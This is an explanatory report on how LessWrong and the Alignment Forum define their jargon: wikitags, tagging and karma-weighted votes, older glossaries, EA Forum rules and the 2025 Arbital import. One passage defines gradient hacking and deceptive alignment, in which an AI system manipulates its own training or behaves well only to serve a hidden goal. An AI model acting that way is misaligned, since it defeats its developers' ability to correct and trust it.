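# Wikitags and jargon glossaries on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum

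## What are LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and why do they need a dictionary?

LessWrong is an online forum about human reasoning. Since opening in 2009, it has also hosted much discussion of the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. The AI Alignment Forum is its smaller, more technical sister site, where researchers discuss alignment, the problem of making very powerful AI systems act according to human values.

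Writers on both sites use a lot of jargon, meaning words or special senses of ordinary words that outsiders do not readily understand. Readers can look up many of these words in wikitags, which are pages with an editable description of a concept and usually a list of posts about it. In late 2024, LessWrong also began using a language model to draft glossaries for individual posts.

### Who may post, and where

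LessWrong grew out of Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006 with the economist Robin Hanson and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as its main authors. According to a short history on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his old blog posts, known as the Sequences, as its first content. Around 2013, Yudkowsky turned to writing fan fiction, Scott Alexander, another popular author, started his own blog, and activity on LessWrong declined. Oliver Habryka, in *Lightcone Infrastructure*, described the site in 2016 as "basically dead" and blamed outdated software and a lack of dedicated moderators. He decided to rebuild it in 2017, and the new version opened late that year with a full-time team. The team took the name Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021. It runs LessWrong and the Alignment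 Forum, and donations pay for LessWrong.

LessWrong's official subject is rationality. Its guide for new users calls one way of reasoning more rational than another if it leads to true beliefs and good decisions more often. Members may write about almost anything, from nutrition to quantum physics, but AI has a special place. On the welcome page, the people who maintain the site say they are "predominantly motivated" by the wish to make powerful AI turn out well.

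Anyone can open an account on LessWrong. Moderators read a new user's first post and first comment before they go live, and put the ones they reject on a public page, without the username, so that others can check their decisions. New users can write up to three comments a day and one post a week, and this limit loosens as others upvote their writing. Moderators hold newcomers who write about AI to a higher standard than other newcomers because so many of them now join.

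The Alignment Forum, which the same team launched in 2018, is much harder to join. Several hundred researchers contributed about two thousand posts in its first three years, but the AI Alignment Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* of 2021 put the number of members at only 50 to 100. That figure may well be out of date. It also appears in AI Alignment Forum's *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*, but that page only repeats the text of the 2021 FAQ. Members can post and comment without review. They can also promote other people's posts from LessWrong to the Forum, which is one reason the team gives for choosing members so carefully. Working on alignment for a living is not enough to become a member; several existing members have to be excited about a person's work first. One administrator, replying to a complaint in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*, explained that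 the team does not answer applications directly but considers them in its next round of invitations.

People who are not members of the Alignment Forum can post on LessWrong and hope that a member promotes the post to the Forum, or they can submit it to the Forum themselves. The team promises to decide on submissions within three days and to give at least a sentence of explanation if it rejects one. With either method, the post appears on LessWrong immediately.

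The two sites share one database and one set of accounts, and every post or comment on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong automatically, without anyone's approval. A researcher may therefore write a post for a hundred or so colleagues who know all the terms, but it also reaches LessWrong's much broader readership, with an omega symbol beside the title and a warning that the content may be especially technical.

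### Karma

Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is the item's karma. A user's karma is the sum over everything they have written, and it determines how much their votes count. LessWrong's *Vote Strength*, a page that users edit, lists the weights. An ordinary vote counts for one point, or two once the voter has 1,000 karma. A strong vote, which a user casts by holding the button down, counts for one point from a new account, three at 100 karma, six at 1,000, ten at 25,000 and sixteen at 500,000. Vote strength grows much more slowly than karma, but a strong vote from a user with 500,000 karma can still cancel the ordinary votes of a dozen newcomers.

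Ruben Bloom, who wrote LessWrong's FAQ, justified the weighting by saying that people who have earned the community's trust should have more influence than new sign-ups. A commenter on the *Vote Strength* page recalled that it was also meant to keep sudden waves of new users from swamping the site and its culture. Comments have a separate agreement vote, so readers can reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject. The Alignment Forum keeps its own karma count, which only people with voting rights there can change. Weighted votes also determine whether a tag stays on a post, so karma has some effect on the dictionary too.

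### Where the words come from

People who have argued with each other for years would rather cite an old argument by name than make it again. Bloom listed this among the things that set LessWrong apart, writing that its members make progress by building on "a large number of communally-shared background ideas and concepts." The guide for new users compares the site to a math conference, where everyone assumes that everyone else knows calculus. On LessWrong, the assumed knowledge includes "Conservation of Expected Evidence" and "Making Beliefs Pay Rent."

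"Conservation of Expected Evidence" shows how much a phrase of this kind can hold. It names a consequence of probability theory. A person's present confidence in a claim has to equal the average of the confidence levels they might hold after looking at the evidence, with each level weighted by how likely it is:

P(H) = P(H | E) · P(E) + P(H | not E) · P(not E)

Here H is the claim and E is the evidence. If finding a fingerprint would make a detective surer that the butler did it, then finding no fingerprint has to make the detective less sure, if only slightly. A LessWrong reader can use the four-word phrase to object to a theory whose defender counts every possible result as support. Other regulars will understand the objection, but somebody who has not read the essay will not.

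The Sequences ran to about 700 posts. An edited version from 2015, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (often *Rationality: A-Z* or RAZ), kept about 400 of them, and the site now offers a selection of 50 as a starting point. In a 2014 comment, which the guide for new users cites, Yudkowsky put the Sequences at 60 percent standard positions, 25 percent ideas that a reader could find elsewhere with some hard looking, and 15 percent original ideas. His rough guesses suggest that much of the vocabulary consists of existing words, or of new labels for ideas that other people already had.

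The words come from different places. Some are coined terms, which someone in the community made up. One example is Yudkowsky's "affective death spiral", which in LessWrong's glossary to his book means a halo effect that feeds on itself. The halo effect is the tendency to think well of everything about a person or idea because of one good quality. In the spiral, each good thing someone believes about a cherished theory makes the theory look better, which makes the next good thing easier to believe.

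Borrowed terms come from academic fields or other communities. For example, LessWrong's jargon list includes "black swan", credited to the writer Nassim Nicholas Taleb, who uses it for rare events of enormous size.

LessWrong users also give some ordinary words a narrow sense. The most common is "update", which means to change one's beliefs in response to new evidence, ideally by as much as the evidence warrants.

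These groups overlap. "Affective death spiral" is a coined term, but it builds on the halo effect, which psychologists named. The distinction is useful mainly because each group can confuse readers in a different way. A reader who comes across "affective death spiral" knows to look it up. A reader who comes across "update" may guess roughly right and never notice that the writer meant something more exact. A philosopher who sees a familiar term from philosophy may assume, perhaps wrongly, that it has its usual meaning.

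### Earlier dictionaries

In October 2024 a LessWrong user asked whether there was a big dictionary for all the community's jargon and acronyms. Users had already made several such dictionaries, for different readers. The question is one of about forty posts on *Terminology / Jargon (meta)*, a LessWrong page that collects writing about the site's vocabulary.

The oldest glossary was the list of jargon on the LessWrong Wiki. The *Timeline of the rationality community* dates the wiki to 12 March 2009, one week after users could first post on the site. Volunteer readers wrote the list for anyone who got lost in a discussion. Entries were often a single line, and some were not specific to LessWrong, such as AFAICT ("as far as I can tell") near the top. The editors disagreed about what belonged there. On the list's discussion page on LessWrong, one editor, a "reasonably well-read lay-person,"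 objected after others had removed some additions. This editor wanted to include any word that sent such a reader to Wikipedia in the middle of a comment thread, and most of those words came from philosophy. On that view, a LessWrong dictionary has to explain borrowed terms as well as coined ones, and it soon grows into a general reference work. The list outlived the old wiki, and the revision history of *LessWrong Jargon* on the AI Alignment Forum shows that the page had gone through ninety versions by January 2023.

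The RAZ glossary had the narrower purpose of helping the book's readers understand the terms Yudkowsky uses in it. It was also a community effort that anyone could improve. It seems intended for readers without much science or philosophy, since it explained "algorithm," "ad hominem" and ASCII alongside Yudkowsky's own coinages, such as "alien god" for natural selection.

They also changed their minds about some entries. In one version, "a priori" has roughly its philosophical meaning, describing a claim that is reasonable to believe without any evidence from experience. A later version, AI Alignment Forum's *RAZ Glossary*, puts the local sense first, "before considering the evidence," and the philosophers' stronger sense second. The revision is probably an improvement for readers of the book.

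The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, later produced a dictionary too. Duncan Sabien posted it on LessWrong on 13 August 2022 as *Appendix*, part of CFAR's handbook. It covers the handbook's own vocabulary, so it serves people learning CFAR's techniques rather than LessWrong readers in general. In *CFAR jargon flashcards*, posted the same day, Hauksson (2022) turned the list into a deck for Anki, a program for memorizing things by repetition. The RAZ glossary has an Anki deck as well. Some members evidently want to learn the vocabulary by heart.

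Rationality Cardinality, which *Rationality Cardinality* on analog.games dates to 2015, took this further by turning the vocabulary into a party game. One player draws a question card and acts as judge, and the others each answer with one of the ten cards in their hand. A random card is added as a "control player," and the judge picks a favorite without knowing who played which card. Many of the cards give a LessWrong concept with a concise explanation; others are jokes. One person, who posts as jimrandomh, chose the terms and wrote the definitions for players who might never open a wiki. In the post *Rationality Cardinality*, jimrandomh explained that the definitions came from a systematic search through blog posts and existing glossaries, and that the game should let people learn the jargon quickly and see each concept often enough to remember it. One early player found the cards excellent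 but could not always tell which were jokes.

### One definition for the site, or one for the text

All of these dictionaries are separate from the posts where readers encounter the words, but a wikitag links a description to the posts. A typical one, LessWrong's *Site Meta*, opens with a description of what the category covers, which is discussion of the two websites themselves, followed by a list of posts on the subject. A reader can go from a post to the description, or from the description to everything filed under it. The Concepts page indexes all the wikitags.

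Some wikitags don't define their terms. The October 2024 version of the page on terminology and jargon, for example, had no definition at the top, only pointers to three related pages.

A wikitag has one description for the whole site, so when an editor corrects it, the correction reaches everyone who follows a link to it from any post, old or new. But the description also has to fit every post, and authors do not all use a word in the same way. The old wiki's editors dealt with this by numbering the senses, which left readers to work out which one an author meant. LessWrong Wiki's *Jargon* defines "Bayesian" first as a theory of probability in which people revise subjective estimates as evidence comes in, and second as probabilistic reasoning in general.

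A per-post glossary can spare the reader that work. JargonBot, which LessWrong introduced in late 2024, drafts explanations for the terms in a single post, and by default readers see only those that the post's author has approved. The entry for "Bayesian" then needs to give only the sense in which this author uses it. But two posts may explain the same word differently, and correcting one glossary doesn't correct the others.

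Critics of the vocabulary make three complaints. The first is that terms lose their meaning because people keep using them after forgetting or stretching the original definitions. The second is that newcomers can't follow or join a discussion until they have learned the jargon. The third is that using its own terms cuts the community off from academic researchers who study the same questions under other names.

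## How does a concept get a tag page, and who decides what it says?

Wikitags grew out of a filter for posts about Covid-19. By mid-March 2020, these made up half of LessWrong's new posts, and the team rushed out a single tag so that readers could find or hide them. In April the team began a trial of tags on many subjects, as Ruben Bloom (who posts as Ruby) announced in *[Site Meta] Feature Update* (2020). Only moderators could create tags until July, when the team let every registered user create them and Bloom published a tagging FAQ with the rules.

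Bloom also asked for volunteers to tag the site's archive, arguing in *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* (2020) that people can only build on old work if they can find it. For example, users had written 81 posts over eleven years about anthropics, which deals with what people can infer from the fact that they exist as observers. None were from the previous four months, so a newcomer was unlikely to see any of them on the front page. A progress bar on the front page tracked the tagging of the 4,735 posts with more than 25 karma. It was full by 22 August, when Bloom thanked the volunteers in *Tagging Progress at 100%* (2020). In total, users had applied 15,440 tags to 8,022 posts.

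The team next transferred more than 500 pages from the old wiki, according to *Latest and Greatest Wiki-Tag Updates* (November 2020). Ruby writes in *Pages Imported from the Old Wiki* that the team turned 76 of them into new tags and merged 111 with existing tags. The rest, more than 300, became wiki-only pages, which look like tag pages but can't be attached to posts.

### Adding a tag and voting on it

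To add a tag, a user opens the tag menu on any post, searches for a name and picks one. If no existing tag fits, the user can create one without asking anybody. The team reviews every new tag afterwards and changes or deletes the bad ones. In LessWrong's tagging FAQ, Bloom told users to take this as "reassurance that you can create tags with approximate impunity."

Applying a tag to a post counts as a vote that the tag fits. The site adds up everyone's votes on whether it fits to get a relevance score, and the tag stays on the post as long as that score is above zero. Ordinary and strong votes have the same karma-based weights as votes on posts.

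Relevance scores also determine the default order of posts on a tag's page. A vote therefore reflects both how much the tag applies to the post and how good an example of the subject the post is, as Bloom explained in *[Site Meta] Quick Guide to Tagging* (2020). The best explanation of "bucket errors" (treating two separate questions as if they had to have the same answer) should score high under that tag, while a post that mentions bucket errors among many other ideas should score low. Sorting by karma alone would give a different order. A commenter in *What norms about tagging should the EA Forum have* noted that relevance votes on the EA Forum's forecasting page had put a forecasting newsletter above a more popular post about grants.

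The users and vote weights in this example are invented, but the weights are in line with LessWrong's karma scale. A post uses ant colonies as a model of markets, and Ana tags it "Biology."

| What happens | Vote | Relevance score | Is the tag on the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana adds "Biology" | +2 | 2 | Yes |
| Ben agrees that it fits | +1 | 3 | Yes |
| Carla, a biologist, thinks no biologist would want this post | −2 | 1 | Yes, but lower on the Biology page |
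| Dmitri agrees with Carla | −1 | 0 | No |
| Ana changes her vote to a strong one | +6 instead of +2 | 4 | Yes |
| Carla does the same | −6 instead of −2 | 0 | No |

The tag comes off if its vote total falls to zero. If Ana had been the only voter, she could have clicked "Remove Tag," but that button disappears once somebody else has voted. After that, people can remove a tag only by matching or outvoting its supporters, which newcomers often can't do. In *Tags Discussion/Talk Thread* (2020), which Bloom opened for questions about individual tags, one volunteer reported not having enough voting power to take the "Fiction" tag off a chapter of a story.

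A tag that voters have rejected can also be hard to bring back. One user noticed that when a tag's score was well below zero, the site gave no sign that a new vote had done anything unless it lifted the score above zero. The team promised a fix. The more common problem in 2020 was probably too few votes. Another volunteer pointed out in the *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* that one person can create a tag, describe it and find posts for it, but a decent ordering of those posts takes votes from several people.

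Since January 2023, a language model has applied tags to new posts. Before that, according to *LW Filter Tags (Rationality/World Modeling now promoted in Latest Posts)* (2023), people often took many hours to tag a post, and in the meantime it appeared to readers who had chosen to hide its subject. LessWrong began using a language model to explain the vocabulary in posts almost two years later.

### The rules for a good tag

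The main rule of thumb is that a tag should have three high-quality posts, preferably by two or more authors. The team was already using this rule in April 2020, when a user asked for an "anatomy" tag and said it would mostly be for their own posts. A team member suggested collecting those posts in a sequence instead. There is also a vague upper limit on how many posts a tag should cover. Bloom thought a tag for posts with "reductionistic models" would be useless because hundreds of LessWrong posts have them.

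A coined term can meet this standard quickly. Two posts by its inventor and one by somebody else are enough, and the posts don't have to agree on what the term means. The team also doesn't seem to enforce the rule strictly. In August 2026, LessWrong's full list of tags included "Acute Risk Period" (roughly, the period when humanity is in serious danger of extinction), which had only one post.

The name should be the one most people would search for. Bloom's example was "Emotions" rather than the more technical "Affect." If a word has several senses, the creator adds a qualifier in brackets, as in "Relationships (Interpersonal)." The qualifier goes last so that people looking under R still find the tag. Volunteers discussed whether "Calibration (Probability)" needed one. On LessWrong, calibration means matching one's confidence to how often one is right. One person had hesitated to use the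 tag for a post about estimating how long tasks take, because of the qualifier. Another wanted to keep the qualifier because this sense of "calibration" is LessWrong jargon and a newcomer should be able to understand the name without help.

The description should open with a sentence that gives the tag's name in bold and defines the cluster of posts, and it should link to neighboring tags. Examples, quotations and reading suggestions are optional. Writers needn't sound like Wikipedia, because LessWrong has a narrower audience and, as Bloom saw it, less need to make every sentence defensible. Subjects of only temporary interest are unsuitable for tags, and the team may refuse tags for heated political topics even if the site has posts about them.

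LessWrong's *The Core Tags* lists six broad tags that sit above all these: Rationality, AI Alignment (now just AI), World Modeling, World Optimization, Practical and Community. World Modeling covers posts driven by curiosity about how things work, such as those on science and history. World Optimization covers attempts to improve the world, and Practical covers attempts to improve one's own life. Moderators decide which core tags apply to each post, because a filter that misses half of the AI posts isn't much use to a reader who wants to avoid them. By August 2026, the AI tag had 20,017 posts, World Modeling 8,043, Rationality 5,966, Practical 4,742, World Optimization 4,072 and Community 2,881.

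The team also grades tags, and only moderators can change a grade. Every tag starts as a Stub. It becomes C-Class once it has a basic description and, usually, five to ten decent posts. B-Class tags have a great explanation and great posts. To reach A-Class, a tag also needs top-tier posts in a sensible order, guidance on what to read, and links to related tags and outside resources. A separate grade, Flagged, marks duplicates and possibly unsuitable subjects, such as the 2020 election. When LessWrong introduced the grades in July 2020, "Conservation of Expected Evidence," one of the ideas newcomers are supposed to know, was only C-Class.

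Volunteers found the grades confusing, partly because the team expected more from pages on important subjects. A page on an obscure idea could be A-Class with a few good paragraphs, but "Heuristics and Biases," which is central to the site, could not. One volunteer suggested thinking of the grade as a "neglected-o-meter," and the team member who had been assigning grades agreed. The grades are therefore more useful to editors looking for pages to improve than to readers wondering which definitions to trust.

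### Sorting posts and defining words

In the FAQ, Bloom warned that many people apply a tag without reading its description or looking carefully at the posts already under it, which can easily make the tag "drift" from its intended use. The creator of a tag has one narrow thing in mind, and then other people apply it broadly. Users had put "Biology," for example, on posts that involved any biological system, even when no biologist would have cared to read them. Something similar seems to have happened to "Akrasia," a philosopher's term for acting against one's better judgment. One user complained that most of the posts under it were just about procrastination.

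Bloom's remedy was to put as much of the meaning as possible into the name, since everybody sees that. But a familiar name can mislead readers, which became an issue when a user wanted to rename the tag "Coalitional Instincts" to "Tribalism." The tag's creator objected that "tribalism" usually means attacking the other side, whereas the tag also covered the psychology behind group loyalty and milder behavior, such as showing off one's beliefs. Readers who thought they understood the name might vote against posts that belonged there, the creator argued, while an odder name would at least make them look it up. Another user replied that most readers don't look up unfamiliar names, and guessed that this one was cutting visits to the page by a factor of two to five. The creator then agreed to rename it.

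That argument was about which name would attract the right readers and posts rather than which word was more accurate. Descriptions also serve to gather the right posts, since according to LessWrong's FAQ they "define the cluster of posts the tag is supposed to collect." A good description lets a stranger decide whether a post belongs. A good definition should also tell the reader what a term excludes and where people commonly misuse it. One paragraph can often, but not always, do both.

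For example, LessWrong had one tag for both Bayes' theorem and Bayesianism. The theorem is mathematics that statisticians of every school accept, while Bayesianism is a view about what probabilities are. An editor pointed out that these are "very different things" and that it was awkward to lump them together, but didn't expect this ever to be a problem in practice. The editor is probably right about organizing posts, since most readers interested in one will want posts about the other. But the combined page is a poor introduction for someone who wants to learn what "Bayesian" means.

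Conversely, a distinction can be important in the site's vocabulary but no good for sorting posts. LessWrong writers distinguish epistemic rationality (having true beliefs) from instrumental rationality (achieving one's goals). When a user asked why these weren't core tags, a member of the team answered that they had tried the distinction on sample posts and too many didn't fit clearly on either side.

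Editors do sometimes care about the definition itself. During the 2020 campaign, a volunteer created a tag for category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures through the maps between them. The volunteer knew very little about it and wrote a description that another user, adamShimi, called "completely uninformative and dismissive" about a field with almost 70 years of work behind it. A team member replied that LessWrong should generally define such terms "in their proper standard usage" and note where the site uses them differently. adamShimi then wrote a better description. The volunteer wondered whether leaving the page blank would have been wiser, and the team said no, because a poor description gives the next editor something to fix.

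Experts outside LessWrong can say when a description of a borrowed term like "category theory" is wrong, but for a coined term, editors can only go back to the post that introduced it. Bloom recommended linking to such posts. On the page for "Conservation of Expected Evidence," one editor quoted Yudkowsky, reasoning that there was no way to write a better explanation. Quoting the source may be the safest method, since the original definition stays on the page even if later posts under the tag use the phrase more loosely.

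Some users think that one page shouldn't have both functions. After the Arbital import of 2025, skunnavakkam complained in a comment on *skunnavakkam's Shortform* that most of the tags were stubs and "not very useful for linking to," and that some, such as "Meetups & Local Communities," made odd encyclopedia articles. Habryka answered that the hardest part of any wiki is getting enough people to contribute, and that tagging is much easier than writing. That is a reasonable defense of the combined system, but it also helps explain the stubs, since a volunteer can tag several posts in five minutes and a careful definition takes much longer.

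### Who has the last word

The LessWrong team has the final say on which tags exist and what their descriptions say. It can also override the relevance votes, for instance when it splits a tag in two. Under these rules, the person who coined a term has no more authority over its tag than any other editor. If two users disagree about a tag, they can ask the team to step in.

In the disputes of 2020, though, the team mostly argued its case like everyone else and sometimes changed its mind. A volunteer asked whether the "Fiction" tag belonged on every chapter of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, Yudkowsky's fan fiction novel, or only on the first. The answer was only the first, so the volunteer removed the tag from the later chapters of two other stories and wrote the new norm into the tag's description. Someone then noticed that those chapters were now at the top of the list of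 posts that still needed tags. A team member relayed further arguments, opinion shifted, and the volunteer tagged every chapter of all three works and rewrote the description again.

In another case, a user thought the "Logical Induction" tag was too narrow. Logical induction is one method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that haven't been proved or disproved, but many posts under the tag were about the general problem, logical uncertainty. The user created a "Logical Uncertainty" tag and copied all the posts to it, but couldn't remove the unsuitable ones from the old tag because other people's votes kept them there. A team member first misunderstood and offered to delete the old tag, then settled the matter by offering to look at the user's downvotes and vote the same way.

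The same team member doubted that the site could keep up many such fine distinctions. Each distinction needs clear tag names, descriptions that mention the other tag, and "someone who cares to keep an eye on the tags." Without such a person, posts end up under one tag or the other haphazardly, so the team preferred broader tags by default.

Probably few people care enough about tags to maintain them. A commenter on the *Tagging Open Call / Discussion Thread* asked whether LessWrong needed specialists, or whether readers could just add tags when they noticed a gap. A team member replied that practically all working wikis depend on a fairly small group of very dedicated editors. Bloom hoped to let some of them merge, split and delete tags, and promised discussion pages where they could argue about definitions.

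### How alignment terms reached the index

Readers may not come across a new tag page, because the table of selected tags at the top of the Concepts page is arranged by hand and someone has to add each tag. An entry in that page's edit history on LessWrong shows one editor adding 26 AI tags in a single session of "Christmas wiki editing." The entry is undated, but the editor wonders what to do with the ChatGPT tag, which suggests December 2022.

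The batch included three terms from alignment research. Gradient hacking is when an AI system deliberately influences its own training, for example to protect its goals from change. Deceptive alignment is when a system behaves as its developers want during training only because doing so serves some other goal. Shard theory is the idea that a trained system's values consist of many separate influences, or "shards," each trained to activate in certain situations. All three already had tags, and the editor listed them in the table along with companies, a podcast and the image generator DALL-E.

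The same editor left out 22 other tags, including "Adversarial Training," "Alignment Tax" and "AI Sentience," because they had relatively few posts or "low strategic importance." The editor also left out one tag because its name was too long, and moved others to even out the columns. The editor was open to adding quite a few of the rejected tags if nobody minded "stretching the screen a bit." So whether a term looked like an established part of the field depended on one volunteer's judgment and, to some extent, on the layout. "Adversarial Training" still kept its page, which had 37 posts by August 2026.

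These definitions also reach the Alignment Forum, because the two sites share their wiki pages. LessWrong's *Wiki/Tagging*, the page for posts about the tagging system, has a revision of 24 November 2020 in its history. The Alignment Forum's *Wiki/Tagging* has the same revision, with the label "LW" and with Bloom's full name instead of "Ruby." As a result, anyone with a LessWrong account can edit a description that researchers read on the Forum, even though only invited members can post there without review. (Since 2025, pages may also have lenses, alternative versions that are often by a single author.)

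### Stricter rules on the EA Forum

The EA Forum runs on the same software as LessWrong. When it introduced tags, it let only moderators create them, because the team feared that near-synonyms would spread quickly, such as separate tags for "AI alignment," "AI safety" and "AI risk." LessWrong had a mild version of this problem with its "AI" and "AI Risk" tags. A user complained that technical work on safety sometimes had both and sometimes only the "AI" tag.

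The EA Forum later let its users create tags too. Soon afterwards, a user counted 46 tags with no posts, almost a quarter of the total, and proposed in *Reworking the Tagging System* that anyone creating a tag should have to add it to at least one post. Another user, Michael, started a thread called *Propose and vote on potential tags*, where people could vote on an idea for a tag before creating it. Michael explained that users might hesitate to create a tag alone if they weren't sure it was worth having. The thread was unofficial at first, but the Forum's staff later made it official.

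The Forum has since written down stricter rules than LessWrong's. LessWrong lets voters judge whether a post is relevant enough for a tag. The EA Wiki's draft guidelines suggest that the post or its comments should discuss the subject for at least a paragraph, or about five sentences. Writers should also keep to an encyclopedic tone, give references where appropriate and avoid unnecessary jargon.

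The EA Forum and LessWrong differ most in their rules for new pages about coined terms. On the EA Forum, a new topic needs at least three posts by different authors, not counting the creator's own, and it has to be a central theme of each post. Staff vet every page and, according to the EA Wiki, turn many down because people write them "with the aim of establishing a new term or idea" instead of collecting what the Forum already discusses. Someone who coins a phrase therefore needs three other people to write about it first. On LessWrong, they can create the page straight away and count their own posts towards the three.

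## What changed when Arbital's pages were imported in 2025?

Most descriptions that volunteers wrote in 2020 were short introductions to a list of posts. In February 2025, LessWrong imported much longer explanations from Arbital, a defunct website that Eliezer Yudkowsky had conceived as a successor to Wikipedia. The team rebuilt its wiki to accommodate them. A page can now have several alternative explanations of the same concept, and readers' votes affect which pages people see first.

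### Why Arbital closed

Yudkowsky pitched Arbital to the programmer Alexei Andreev in the summer of 2014. Andreev looked into similar projects, found "a huge graveyard" of them and said no. He changed his mind in January 2015 because he had no better ideas for a startup. Yudkowsky designed the site and Andreev wrote the code, according to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018).

Arbital's developers wanted each page to explain a single concept, unlike Wikipedia articles, which they thought mostly list facts. Pages would also record which concepts a reader needed first, so that the site could put together a reading order for each person. This would have helped with LessWrong's jargon. In a plan for Arbital's future, the developers noted that LessWrong told newcomers to read the Sequences, and proposed sending them to the one concept they were missing instead. Their best guess was that LessWrong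 would one day become an archive and Arbital would officially replace it.

Arbital never found enough writers. In 2016, when mathematics was its main subject, about a dozen regulars wrote a few pages every week. Between 50 and 200 people a day read the site, mostly because Yudkowsky's old guide to Bayes' theorem redirected there. Andreev concluded that almost nobody would spend the time to write the intuitive explanations everyone wanted to read. He also blamed the way the team worked. He often joked that they would end up with a website only one person in the world could use, and Yudkowsky did ask for many features that hardly anyone went on to use.

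Arbital switched from explanations to online debate, but that didn't help. In early 2017 the three developers disagreed about what to do next, and two left. Andreev spent the rest of the year working on a blogging platform, then gave up, burned out. The software went to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organization where Yudkowsky works.

By 2025 nobody could log in to Arbital, and its pages loaded slowly or not at all. *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* (2025) describes how the LessWrong team and MIRI moved the public pages to LessWrong. Yudkowsky had written about a quarter of a million words of them, mostly about alignment, and the rest were by others, including the alignment researchers Nate Soares and Paul Christiano. The lists of prerequisites were imported too, but they are read-only and appear only on the old pages. Writers can't add them to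 new pages, so LessWrong didn't get the part of Arbital that would have helped newcomers most.

### New ways to define a word

Most of Arbital's pages would have made poor tags, so the team let users create wiki-only pages. Before that, most wiki-only pages were left over from the old wiki. Ruby explained that the team had considered them too minor for a tag, too close to another concept, or not really about a concept.

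LessWrong's *What's a Wikitag?* (2025) recommends the wiki-only setting for very specific ideas and for pages that overlap with an existing tag. "Bayes' rule: Probability form," for example, can have its own page while the posts stay together under the main Bayes tag. A wiki-only page can also explain how two similar ideas differ without anyone having to sort posts between two tags. But the rule of thumb about three good posts can't apply to a page without posts, so such a page is weaker evidence that anyone besides its author uses the term.

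Hovering over a link to a wiki page shows a preview, which by default contains the page's first paragraph. Editors can now write a separate summary for the preview, or several with their own titles. This is probably the most useful new feature for someone in the middle of a difficult post. It also means the first paragraph no longer has to both tell taggers which posts belong and tell readers what the word means. The drawback is that if an editor corrects the page but forgets to update the summary, the preview still shows the old definition.

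Writers can also link to pages that don't exist yet. These redlinks appear in red, which on Arbital meant that nobody had explained the idea yet. A redlink may prompt somebody to write the page, but until then readers have to find the meaning elsewhere. Inline reactions let readers respond to a particular passage of a wiki page, so they can express doubt about a sentence without rewriting it.

A page's edit history now covers the main text, lenses, summaries, comments and every use of the page as a tag. In the history of the Alignment Forum's page on tagging, for example, a text revision from 15 February 2025 appears next to a run of entries about posts that people had tagged. Readers who want to know how a definition has changed have to pick out the text edits from the other entries.

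### Lenses

Lenses let one page hold several full-length explanations, each under its own tab. The announcement calls them "opinionated tabs." A writer can link to a particular lens as well as to the page.

Every wiki has to decide which edits to accept, and one commenter on the announcement argued that lenses make this easier. Experts who read a Wikipedia article on their own subject often think they could write a much better one, but that takes a lot of work, and the existing version's author is attached to it and will argue for restoring it. On LessWrong, the expert can write a new lens and leave the earlier text alone. Readers' likes determine the order of the lenses, so a better version can eventually move ahead of the older one. The commenter also hoped that lenses would let people write in their own voice, since wikis tend to read as if a committee had written them.

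Before the import, Oliver Habryka had discussed the idea with the essayist Gwern, who was skeptical. Gwern argued in *Proposal* (2024) that people have repeatedly tried wikis with parallel versions, usually because they were fed up with Wikipedia's need for consensus, and that none has really succeeded. So few people edit a wiki that dividing them among several versions leaves most versions useless, and their authors soon abandon them. Gwern gave Arbital as an example.

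Gwern suggested instead that each page have one consensus entry that anyone could edit, with signed entries below it that only their authors could edit. For example, the alignment researcher TurnTrout could write a signed entry on the phrase "reward is not the optimization target." If the phrase became accepted jargon, somebody could copy that entry into the consensus one, where everyone could improve it. Readers would always know which text was the community's definition and which was one person's opinion. Lenses don't make this distinction as clearly, because a personal lens can rise to the top through likes alone.

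There is a convincing case that lenses get people to write, but a less convincing one that they settle what a word means. Wikipedia editors who disagree about a word have to find a sentence they can all accept, whereas two LessWrong editors can each write a lens and leave the disagreement unresolved. Readers who follow a link from a post to the page then can't tell which meaning the poster intended, unless the link goes to a specific lens. Likes don't resolve this either, because people may like a lens for its clarity or because they agree with it.

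This problem doesn't arise if the lenses explain the same idea to different readers. An introduction for programmers and another for professors of decision theory can agree completely about the meaning. Users weren't sure which kind LessWrong's lenses were meant to be, as became clear when they argued about the word "lens".

One user asked for a more descriptive name than "lens," such as "variant" or "alternative." Another found those too imprecise and suggested "perspective," because they saw a lens as one person's opinionated view of a topic. A third disagreed, saying lenses were simply versions for different audiences. Someone replied that the third user had apparently used the word "version" without noticing, which was a good reason to adopt it, though it might be too common to sound like a technical term. Another user found "lens" disorienting because it suggested a view that software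 generates from the same underlying data.

Everyone in the thread knew the ordinary word "lens," but they understood its meaning on LessWrong in at least three different ways. "Version" would have been the better choice for newcomers. It would not have conveyed that a lens may contain one person's opinions, but "lens" didn't reliably convey that either.

### Whose text and whose votes

Under the 2020 rules, a term's inventor had no special authority over its page. The import partly changed this for Arbital's authors. The team invited edits to stubs and unfinished pages but announced "a substantially higher bar" for edits to the best Arbital pages, especially those in a single author's voice.

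This is understandable, since a long argument by one person easily becomes incoherent when strangers rewrite parts of it. But some of these pages are the site's main entries for important alignment terms, such as "corrigibility" (roughly, an AI's willingness to let its developers correct it). Yudkowsky's wording there is now harder to change than a volunteer's tag description. Someone who disagrees with it can write a lens, but the new lens will start with no likes.

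Likes replaced an older system in which readers voted on individual edits. That system was supposed to reward good contributions, but it didn't work well, and it wouldn't have told readers which pages were good. A like counts as much as the user's strong vote, isn't anonymous, and has no effect on anyone's karma. Likes determine the order of pages on the Concepts page, where each page ranks by the highest score among its main text and its lenses. The announcement gives this example:

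| Page | Score of the main text | Score of its lens | Score that counts for ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 50 | 50 |
| B | 40 | No lens | 40 |

Page A comes first even though readers prefer page B's main text. The rule makes sense if the aim is to lead people to the best explanation of anything. But LessWrong gives more weight to votes from users with more karma, so five users with 25,000 karma each can give a lens its 50 points, while page B's 40 points could come from forty people with new accounts.

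In the first weeks, the ranking largely reflected the taste of two staff members. A user complained that "Rationality Quotes," a tag with 136 posts, was many clicks down the list because nobody had liked it. One of the staff members replied that much of the existing karma came from going through the pages with a colleague, Ben Pace, and that this page hadn't seemed worth boosting, though anyone who disagreed could like it.

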